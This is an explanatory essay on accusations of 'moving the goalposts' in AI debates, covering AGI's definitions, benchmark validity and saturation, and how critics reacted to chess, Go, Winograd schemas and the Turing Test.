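# Moving the goalposts in AI: who should set the bar for claims of human-level capability

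## What does "moving the goalposts" mean in arguments about AI?

Moving the goalposts means changing a stated criterion after learning the result, only to keep a conclusion. Defenders and critics of artificial intelligence (AI) accuse each other of it. Defenders say that critics took chess as a sign of thinking until IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and then decided that chess was mere calculation. Critics say that AI companies set out to build a machine that could do anything a person can, and now use the same name for one that outperforms an ordinary person at desk work.

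The complaint about chess is called the AI effect. In the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's version, as retold in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, people redefine "real intelligence" to keep it exclusive to humans.

Both accusations appeared in one exchange in 2023. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was not far off. Legg defined AGI as a machine that does better than a typical human on virtually all the cognitive tasks that humans can typically do, and added that some people now wanted a bar so high that most humans would fail it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that Legg's standard "drops the basketball rim from 10 feet to 7". In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus recalled that eighteen months earlier nobody had objected to a definition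 that required "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

Legg and Marcus disagree largely about what to compare the machine with. Legg compares it with a typical person, while Marcus compares it with what people expect of a tool, arguing that nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human at long multiplication. A claim of human-level capability means little until the speaker names the tasks and the comparison group, which might be average adults, experts or the best person in the world.

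These disputes often involve three parties. Developers are companies that build AI systems, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Critics dispute claims about those systems. Evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test the systems.

### Four changes under one name

People use "moving the goalposts" for at least four different acts, which a hypothetical example can help distinguish. Suppose a hospital announces that it will call a program a competent translator if the program scores 80 out of 100 on a written exam.

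If the program scores 83 and a sceptical doctor says the pass mark should have been 95, the doctor is raising the threshold. If it scores 71 and the company selling it says 70 is good enough, since plenty of working translators do no better, the company is lowering the threshold. The doctor could instead respond to the 83 by replacing the test, dropping the written exam and asking the program to interpret between a nurse and a frightened patient. Or the program might score 60, and the company might accept the exam and the pass mark but redefine "translator", the word whose application the exam was meant to settle, by saying it only ever meant a tool that makes rough drafts for a human to correct.

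A changed threshold is easy to spot because readers can compare the old number with the new one. A new test or a new meaning is harder to spot, and either side can introduce one. The company could find an easier exam, or the doctor could decide that real translation requires sympathy with the patient, which no exam will show. Some changes are fair. If the doctor had learned that the exam paper leaked, it would be reasonable to ask for a new one.

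Redefinition is the hardest of these to blame on anyone, because a word's meaning can drift without anybody announcing a change. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how this happened to AGI. The term at first meant a machine able to do any human task, including making coffee or fixing a car. Then it meant any task a person could do at a computer, and more recently most of the economically valuable ones. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell connects the dropping of physical tasks with the discovery that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. That timing looks suspicious, since the tasks dropped were the ones machines were failing. But a company that adopted the term late may never have promised a machine that could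 do physical tasks.

Critics have also been accused of moving the goalposts. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an opinion piece from a consultancy, points out that Marcus helped to develop one definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to ten requirements taken from a bet. Forrester thinks several of these look more like requirements for superintelligence.

### From an ability to a public claim

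Most claims about AI abilities now rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. It breaks a benchmark's use into four steps: a phenomenon (the ability someone cares about), a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In its worked example, GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write short answers to the problems, and the metric counts answers that match the key exactly. Someone may then claim that the model can reason.

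Raising or lowering a threshold changes which scores are enough to support the claim. Replacing the test changes the proxy used to measure the ability. Changing the definition makes the claim about a different ability under the same name.

The link between an ability and the task meant to test it can fail even when nobody moves the goalposts, usually because people disagree about what the ability is. Of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many took at least some of their questions from readily available data, which can skew a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a mathematics contest that bars calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a model's score on its problems is a poor guide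 to how the model handles large numbers.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists needed the concept because they can't observe personality traits directly, and "reasoning" in a language model can't be observed directly either. About half of the reviewed papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark had construct validity.

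Other problems can distort a model's score on a task. The model may have been trained on the test questions, which researchers call contamination. Models did markedly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, also points to wrong answer keys and to studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem changed the results.

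Scores also depend on the harness, the software that controls a model's memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator. If another team didn't, the two scores would measure different things under the same benchmark name, which is why Bean and colleagues would build the arithmetic into the benchmark's scoring. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that scores on the same set of problems differed by as much as 37 percentage points depending on the interface. A developer and a critic can therefore each cite an accurate score and reach opposite conclusions.

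The public usually enters the argument when someone turns a score into a claim about ability. That inference has a logical weakness, which better questions reduce but never quite remove. A system with the ability will pass a good test, but there may be other ways to pass, so passing doesn't prove the ability. This seldom matters much with people, because someone who does well in a bar exam can usually do many of the other things lawyers do. Mitchell objects to giving such exams to machines because the same score doesn't provide that assurance. Yet Kearns writes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as though they were the capability. Even GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues consider generally valid for grade-school mathematics, becomes doubtful when someone treats the result as evidence of "logical reasoning".

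A model's published results may also change. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised some of GPT-6 Astra's results and kept changing others after the launch.

One more term causes confusion here. A benchmark reaches saturation when the leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, set two conditions: the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and they lie near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the scores bunch together, they call the benchmark stagnated. To measure the bunching they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce:

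R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 0 when the models clearly differ and reaches 1 when they tie. The method calculates the standard error as if a benchmark of n questions had only √n, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 92%, the index is about 0.86, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. If the fifth-best scores only 80%, the index falls to about 0.11. But if the best scores 30% and the fifth-best 27%, the index is about 0.96, even though every model gets most of the questions wrong. This happens because the method uses the best score so far as the ceiling, and Akhtar and colleagues accept that a high index can go with poor performance.

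They found an index of 0.7 or more for 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. That is a good reason to stop using those benchmarks to rank the leading models. Taken alone, it is weak evidence that machines have mastered the tasks, and it doesn't show how the models compare with people, because the index includes no human score. A developer who announces that a benchmark is saturated and a critic who asks for a new one may be reacting to the same fact, and neither has yet said anything about human-level capability.

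### Where the term AGI came from

People know roughly what "grade-school mathematics" covers when they discuss GSM8K. The difficulty with AGI starts with defining the ability itself, and it goes back to the term's two separate origins.

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how new technologies might set off an arms race. Gubrud meant AI systems that are at least roughly as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in almost any part of an industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The paper's examples include managing a mine or factory, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. The systems had to be able to take a person's place, but they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

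Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond" and needed a title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. In a 2013 interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he conceded that narrow AI is real AI too. When he emailed friends for title ideas, Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm but found nothing better. Philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed rude to the builders of a chess player as strong as Deep Blue. The group learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Goertzel describes Gubrud's use of the term as "in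 passing", which undersells it a little, since the paper explicitly defines it.

The group wanted a name for AI's original goal of building a thinking machine. The field had begun with that goal in the 1950s, but in the 1970s and 1980s most of it turned to specific problems with special-purpose solutions. Many AGI researchers see AGI as simply the original "AI" with a "G" added, according to Wang's online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative" because it sorted researchers into those with a serious goal and those supposedly wasting their time, although work on narrow problems such as games later helped the whole field.

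Almost from the start, people used the term "artificial general intelligence" with two different criteria in mind, and a machine might meet only one of them. Gubrud asked whether a machine could replace people in an operation. Goertzel and Legg's circle asked about the breadth of a mind. They took "general" from psychology, where the "g factor" is the common element that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

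### Generality and level

The founders did not use "general" to mean capable of everything. Goertzel wrote that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, since every system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that an AGI has "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". Because of the condition "given proper experience", someone who has never seen a chessboard but could learn the game is general in this sense, and a test of what a system can already do will miss that potential.

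Others read the "G" in AGI differently. Wang lists people who take it to mean solving every problem that humans can solve, and many current arguments about language models rely on this reading. Some theorists mean solving every problem that any computation could solve, which is a precise standard, but no machine that can be built will meet it. In Wang's own research tradition, a system only has to be able to try any problem it can represent. Critics of AGI research have sometimes attacked the idea that AGI would solve every possible problem, which Wang says no AGI researcher ever proposed.

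None of these readings specifies how well the machine must perform. Generality is the range of things a system can do or learn, and level is how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the first large language models were barely articulate and yet general. Years earlier, Goertzel had formally defined the generality of intelligence separately from its degree, and he still calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

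In everyday use, people conflate the two. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence or consciousness. He thinks AGI arrived with language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended set of tasks. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent machine would learn better than people do from far less reading.

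The range of tasks that AGI is expected to cover has therefore narrowed from anything a person does to paid work at a computer, while many people now require better-than-human performance. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether its new model met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A user would first have to choose a range of tasks and a level of performance, and different choices could lead to opposite answers.

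## Have critics raised the bar each time a machine met it?

Defenders of AI usually accuse critics as a group of raising the bar. A fair test must compare the criterion a particular critic named before a machine met it with what the same critic said afterwards. Few critics left a record of both. Of those who did, some plainly raised the bar, and one openly said so. The critic with the worst reputation for raising it has a better defence than his accusers acknowledge.

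### The sayings behind the AI effect

The usual slogan for the AI effect is "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", which people credit to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler corrected the wording in his *CV*, writing that around 1970 he had said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation was in print by 1979, when Hofstadter included it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and named it Tesler's Theorem.

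The popular version is a criticism of how people use the name of a research field, and it is nearly harmless because researchers naturally work on unsolved problems. Tesler's own version is about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence. They have to conclude that whatever a machine can do isn't intelligence, and Tesler thought they treated animals the same way.

In her history *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who responded to each new program by saying it wasn't thinking. She also noticed an "odd paradox" that doesn't depend on critics: other fields absorb AI's practical successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Wired in 2002 that once people understand how a piece of intelligence works, they call it just a computation. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025)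 points to a similar idea from 1948, when Alan Turing wrote that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a machine whose behaviour we can explain and predict.

If Turing and Brooks are right, the bar can rise without anybody defending human pride, because explaining an ability is enough to make it look unintelligent. But their remarks are about people in general. Chess is the best case for checking whether a particular critic raised the bar.

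### Who said that chess would show intelligence

The strongest claim for chess came from people who were building AI. In a 1958 paper on chess programs, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They were trying to build a program that played somewhat as people do, by considering only promising moves. A champion of that kind might well have taught them a lot about thinking. In 1957, Simon had predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

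In February 1996 Deep Blue won the opening game of its first match against Kasparov but lost the match, and a New York Times reporter asked several scientists, including Simon, what this meant. In the resulting article, The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, Simon admitted he hadn't understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would bring computers level with people. But he said "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking", because the program also evaluated positions and discarded useless moves. So one of the three people who set the 1958 bar accepted, more or less, that a machine was meeting it. Writers who put the 1958 sentence next to a philosopher's dismissive remark from the 1990s make it look as though the same community said both.

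In that article, the philosopher John Searle dismissed Deep Blue as "a hunk of junk" and compared it with a pocket calculator. He believed that human intelligence requires consciousness, and he had argued since 1980 that running a program cannot by itself produce a mind. He had therefore not raised the bar, but no chess result could have met it.

### What Dreyfus said about chess

The day after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Daniel Dennett appeared on the American television programme The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer. Dreyfus, who had criticised AI since the 1960s, granted that the win was a significant achievement but thought it had no bearing on whether computers would become intelligent as people are. He argued that chess is a formal game cut off from everyday life, and that a fast enough machine can win by calculation. Dennett replied that this was when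 sceptics would start moving the goalposts, and that Dreyfus was doing it. He said Dreyfus had been sure thirty years earlier that no machine could ever play chess.

Dreyfus replied that he had put up with this story for 35 years. In 1965 he had written only that no computer could yet play even amateur chess.

Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, checked both men's claims against the record. In his 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus mentioned that the program built by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Journalists later turned this into a prediction that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old, and often added that a program at MIT beat Dreyfus himself in 1967. A 1966 item in The New Yorker had contributed to the misreading. It quoted Simon's ten-year forecast and reported Dreyfus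 as saying that computers "can't, and won't", which was correct if it meant "within ten years".

However, Dreyfus was too generous to himself when he claimed on television to have said from the beginning that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. The 1965 report does imply this, since it holds that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit. But it also lists chess among "uncomputable games". Martin and Williams reconstruct the reasoning roughly as follows. A computer might work through every line of play, but this is hopeless because there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games. It might use a mathematical shortcut, as computers can for the matchstick game nim, but nobody knew of one for chess. Or it might narrow the search with rules of thumb taken from good players, but Dreyfus thought this would fail because experts know when to break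 such rules and can't put that knowledge into further rules.

Dreyfus (1965) drew an even stronger general conclusion in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He divided intelligent activity into four types and held that programmers could handle only two of them. Significant progress on the other two, which included high-level chess, would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort". Deep Blue had custom chips, but it was a conventional digital computer.

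Deep Blue also avoided the argument in a way that Dreyfus hadn't considered, by using experts' know-how without anyone stating it as a rule. It stored 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position matched one of them, the program gave extra credit to moves that had worked for strong players, and sometimes it played the proven move without searching.

So Dennett was wrong about "never", but Dreyfus did change his emphasis. In 1965 he stressed what computers could not do in practice, while in 1997 he stressed what they could do in principle and said everybody had known they would win eventually. The informal, everyday world was already central to his argument in the 1960s, so he did not invent the demand that a machine cope with it as an excuse after the match.

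The story continued to circulate despite the correction. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* claimed that Dreyfus had said in his 1992 book that formidable chess computers would forever remain science fiction. In 2017, Dennett told the BBC that Dreyfus had said computers would never play good chess, though Dennett had heard him deny it on air twenty years earlier.

### Hofstadter changes his mind about chess

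The case against Hofstadter is much stronger, because he had written his prediction down. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. A program that could do so would be a general intelligence, and it might tell you that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He did warn that these speculations were personal opinions and might change as AI developed.

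Douglas Hofstadter had changed his mind by February 1996, before Kasparov had lost a match to a computer. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times, adding that he now realised it didn't. He said a player could bypass deep thinking, the way a machine can fly without flapping its wings.

In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, judged that events had "thoroughly disproved" Hofstadter's prediction, since Deep Blue rested on the narrowest possible principles and couldn't answer "What is checkmate?" Yet he also called Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, finding where the program was weak and exploiting it. Davis added that even if a later program defeated this human advantage at chess, a reasoner who can abstract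 would still be far more creative and adaptable than one who can't. Davis thus made clear before the rematch that he would not treat a computer's win as a sign of general intelligence, though his argument also looks like an excuse prepared in advance.

Part of Hofstadter's change was good reasoning. In 1979 he believed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. When a program that could beat almost everyone turned out not to be generally intelligent, he was right to drop the belief rather than call the program generally intelligent anyway.

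Hofstadter also lowered his view of chess, which is harder to defend. His 1979 book had treated chess as a creative pursuit comparable to composing music or writing. In 1996 he said that it lacked deep emotional qualities and that music and literature were loftier. Nothing about Deep Blue's design supports that change, because whatever emotional depth chess has for its players was there before Deep Blue played.

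At the same time he named a new bar, saying he would feel it was "a terrible thing" if a computer created music or literature at an artistic level. He kept his low opinion of chess machines for years. In 2007 he acknowledged that he wouldn't have expected "a rather boring kind of chess program architecture" to defeat the champion, but he still saw nothing like human thought in it. In a 2013 profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he asked "so what?" about Deep Blue, arguing that it revealed nothing about how Kasparov understands a board.

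### Other people who guessed wrong

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, did not downgrade chess as a sign of intelligence when Deep Blue surprised him. In 1996 he had told his students that computers were many years from challenging the best human players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he admitted the mistake and attacked the popular excuse that Deep Blue merely searched "blindly". If a grandmaster's skill comes largely from comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions, he argued, we call it insight because the grandmaster is unaware of doing it. A computer making the same comparisons would play just as intelligently, even though we could see how it did so. McDermott's reservation was about breadth, since Deep Blue couldn't pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He settled on calling it "a little bit" intelligent.

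McDermott used Hofstadter's image of flight to reach the opposite conclusion. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Both men accepted that the machine worked differently from a person, but they disagreed about whether "thinking" refers to a result or to the way of getting it, which no further chess match could settle.

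Kasparov became more impressed as the machines improved. In January 1988, reporters asked him whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered, "No way" (Scientific American, 1990). A computer did so ten months later. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* (1996), he said he had glimpsed artificial intelligence when Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn with no forced way of winning it back. After losing the 1997 match, he complained that Deep Blue should start playing "real chess" and asked for a neutral sponsor for another contest, but he was disputing the conditions of the match. His adviser Frederic Friedel reported that Kasparov still judged intelligence by performance and thought that whether to call the machine's play number crunching was mostly a question of semantics.

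### Go, and how a crowd can seem to move

Even before Kasparov lost, people were suggesting a replacement for chess. The forecaster Paul Saffo asked in the 1996 Times report what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and proposed the board game Go or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. In 1997 The New York Times explained that Go looked much harder for computers because players start with an empty board, fight several battles at once and often struggle to tell who is ahead. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the paper it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go.

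It took nineteen years. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned from human games and from playing against itself, so the objection to brute force no longer fitted well. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) recounts that the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who were following the reactions, kept hearing a different objection, that this wasn't real intelligence but "just mimicry and pattern matching". They noticed that conversations drifted towards whatever AI couldn't yet do.

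From outside, the AI effect usually looks like critics raising the bar each time a machine meets it, but this doesn't show that any of them changed their mind. Suppose that in 1990 Ann will accept a machine as intelligent if it beats the chess champion, Ben if it beats a top Go player, and Carla if it writes a good novel. In 1997 Ann concedes and stops writing sceptical columns. A journalist who needs a sceptic now calls Ben, and after 2016 calls Carla. Newspaper readers see "the critics" retreat from chess to Go to novels, although all three have kept the standards they set in 1990.

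On television, Dennett offered the writer Edgar Allan Poe, who died in 1849, and Dreyfus as examples of the same scepticism. Lists of proposed tests can also mislead by grouping different people's views together. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025) collects criteria for machine intelligence, from Turing's imitation game of 1950 to a 2024 scheme that grades systems by how many people they outperform. Nearly every entry comes from different people, so the list does not show the same critics repeatedly raising the bar.

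In a Scientific American essay on shifting definitions, a friend of the writer argues that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike if they could have seen it. That may be true, but nobody asked them, and many of the people who now deny that AI is humanlike were children in 1995 or had never thought about the question.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Some of the people who proposed one language test also judged whether machines had passed it. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as an alternative to the Turing Test. It is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who devised the first of its paired questions. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", readers know at once that "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help,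 because the two sentences have the same structure, and the three researchers chose examples in which simple word statistics shouldn't help either. A reader seems to need some knowledge of how objects fit into containers.

"The Winograd Schema Challenge" claimed, in its strongest form, that anything able to answer a series of its questions about what a pronoun refers to would very probably be thinking in the full sense we usually reserve for people.

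A 2016 competition offered a prize for scoring 90% on the test, but the best entry scored only 58%. Three years later, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI took RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and trained it further on tens of thousands of similar puzzles. It then scored 90.1% on the original problems, close to what people score.

In the 2022 paper *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis, Morgenstern, Marcus and two other researchers conceded that machines had beaten the test, but not that the machines had common sense. They concluded that the schemas measured common sense less well than the challenge's designers had hoped.

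Davis and Morgenstern therefore moved the bar after a machine met it. They said so publicly, and they had evidence to support the change, because models that solved the schemas still failed at other everyday reasoning. But "The Winograd Schema Challenge" had claimed in 2012 that a machine that succeeded would very probably be thinking, and had expressed confidence that the test ruled out easy ways to pass. Marcus would have little sympathy for a company that withdrew a criterion this way after failing it.

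Other tests of common sense have followed the same pattern. In *Summits and Goalposts*, the pseudonymous essayist gus1365199 recalls that "we" (again, it is unclear who) used to think everyday facts captured something essential about understanding, until language models reached the top of CommonSenseQA, a benchmark of questions about such facts.

### Lists of things that language models could not do

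Critics of language models have published their examples with dates, so anyone can try the same questions on a newer model. In January 2020 Marcus listed failures of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When the prompt was an unfinished sentence about what you start when you drop matches on logs in a fireplace, GPT-2 produced "ick". When the prompt described someone leaving clothes at the dry cleaner's and not collecting them, it gave the clothes' location as "my mom's house".

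GPT-3 came out that summer and did better on such questions. Marcus and Davis tried 157 prompts for a new list, and by their own count GPT-3 failed nearly half. In one, a thirsty person accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with the person's death. In another, a lawyer's suit is dirty, and GPT-3 had the lawyer decide to wear a bathing suit to court.

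Later models handle all of these easily. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried the old prompts on newer versions of GPT-3, found that they answered most of them correctly, and argued that such mistakes would keep disappearing as models got larger. Marcus replied that the individual examples mattered less than the kinds of error behind them, such as faulty physical or social reasoning, and that he expected those kinds of error to continue.

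Marcus has a decent defense. The claim that a machine has the flexibility of a human mind is so broad that one important missing ability is enough to refute it. A critic can therefore find a new gap in each new model and keep saying "not yet" without changing any criterion, as long as the gaps matter to human intelligence. But Marcus had also argued that models of this kind couldn't reach understanding by growing larger, and the repaired examples count against that claim. If a whole class of problems is out of reach, a critic should be able to turn it into a benchmark that models keep failing year after year. Moving from the examples to the class made Marcus's position harder to refute, at least until he bet money on particular tasks.

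Davis has the longest record of these critics. In 1996 he complained that Deep Blue couldn't say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Any current chatbot can explain both. He went on to the Winograd schemas and then to the GPT-3 prompts, and machines eventually passed those as well. Davis kept replacing the test, but for a quarter of a century he was trying to measure much the same thing, the ability to reason flexibly about ordinary things. A developer can fairly object that he never said which test would be the last.

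Hofstadter also published a list, but his response was quite different. In June 2022 he and a colleague, David Bender, reported in The Economist that GPT-3 gave straight answers to absurd questions. It gave a record time for walking across the English Channel and a date for the second time the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt. Hofstadter concluded that the model had no idea how clueless it was.

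About a year later, after the release of GPT-4, he told a podcast interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he expected AI to overtake people before long. He listed chess, Go, translation and poetry among the goals once thought unreachable that machines had now met. That partly reversed his verdict of 1996, because he again counted beating Kasparov as progress. He had also said in 1996 that he would be appalled if computers ever reached the level of art. In 2023 he was appalled, though he still had little respect for the writing. In The Atlantic that summer, he called an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice a travesty. The interview suggests that he was not trying to protect human uniqueness at any cost.

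The time between a complaint about a model and a fix has become very short. Martin and Williams, who had regularly asked ChatGPT for logical proofs since its release, wrote in 2025 that deductive logic didn't seem to be its strongest suit "so far, at least". They were right to qualify the claim, because models now write proofs that a computer can check line by line.

### Do people redefine humanity when they read about AI?

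Examples of individual critics can't establish whether the public behaves as Tesler thought. Santoro and Monin (2023) tested this in five studies with a total of 5,111 participants. They first asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each of 20 human attributes. From the answers, they identified ten "shared" attributes, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten "distinctive" ones, such as having a personality, holding beliefs and feeling love.

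In the main experiment, around 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about what makes trees remarkable. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than those who had read about trees. Further studies tested whether the effect came merely from thinking of a non-human thing as human, or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. In the last study, mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

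Readers of the AI article did not rate logic or language as less essential after learning that machines were good at them, a result Santoro and Monin stress in their summary. The participants instead put more weight on other attributes. The researchers had also expected them to downgrade the shared attributes, as the AI effect, as usually described, would predict.

Another reason for caution is that the experiment asked what is essential to being human, and someone can think love more essential than logic without changing their view of what intelligence is. It compared two groups rather than tracking whether individuals changed their minds. The published abstract and summaries give the direction of the effect but not its size, so it's hard to say how much it might matter in an argument about a real machine. The participants also read about AI before ChatGPT made language models familiar,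 when most had probably never talked to one.

Using a language model may have a different effect from reading about one. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people to rate two broad capacities, the ability to act and the ability to feel, before and after seeing a model's responses. Afterwards, participants rated themselves higher on both but considered both less uniquely human. This drop in perceived uniqueness is nearly the opposite of raising the bar to keep humans distinct from machines.

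The experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization* suggest one reason why results might differ. When an artificial agent showed social and emotional skills, people attributed a humanlike mind to it, and their judgment of other people fell towards their lower judgment of the machine. When the agent had capabilities that no human has, the effect reversed and people contrasted the two. An article about a revolution in AI may lead readers to contrast people with machines, while a fluent reply on a screen may lead them to see the two as more alike, but this is only a guess. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Santoro and Monin's studies, and none of these experiments measured people's criteria for machine intelligence both before and after a machine met them.

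## What did the Turing Test ask for, and what happened when machines passed it?

The Turing Test began with a paper, whereas chess became a test of machine intelligence through scattered remarks whose meaning people later disputed. In the paper, Alan Turing described a game, forecast how well computers would play it by about 2000, and replied to objections he expected. Language models now pass the usual version of the game. Most arguments against treating this as a sign of intelligence predate the models by decades, so fewer people have changed their criteria than defenders of AI tend to think.

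### The game and the forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) started from a parlour game. An interrogator alone in a room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, probably best by telling the truth. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

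Turing defined that bar as a comparison and attached no number to it. If men fooled interrogators 40% of the time, the machine would need to do about the same. He was also vague about whom the machine should imitate. Later in the paper, a man plays against it instead of a woman. Nearly everyone since has used a simpler version, in which a machine and a person both claim to be human.

The interrogator may ask about anything. In Turing's sample questions, the witness declines to write a sonnet, solves a small chess problem, and takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764. The answer, 105,621, is wrong by 100, probably on purpose. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

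The test's famous figures come from a different passage, where Turing wrote that he believed computers would play the imitation game so well in about fifty years that an average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance" of identifying them correctly after five minutes. This means the machine would fool at least 30% of interrogators. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the test's criterion. It would be an odd pass mark, because interrogators who are right 70% of the time can usually tell the difference.

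Turing expected about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to be enough. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed the test, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6,500 times as much storage at sixteen bits each.

### A definition, a sign or a replacement?

Turing declined to define thinking because he thought a definition based on ordinary usage would lead to settling the matter by opinion poll, which he called absurd. He considered the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and wrote that his questions about the game "replace" it.

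However, Turing also called the game a "criterion", and he treated success as a sufficient sign of thinking but not a necessary one. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but so differently from a person that it loses. He found this objection very strong, but said it needn't trouble anyone if a machine did play well. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he again avoided defining thinking, and added that the machine should have to fool a considerable proportion of a jury "who should not be expert about machines".

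Someone who asks whether a machine that passed the Turing Test really thinks is returning to a question that Turing proposed to drop. This moves the goalposts only if the person had accepted his proposal, and many people never did.

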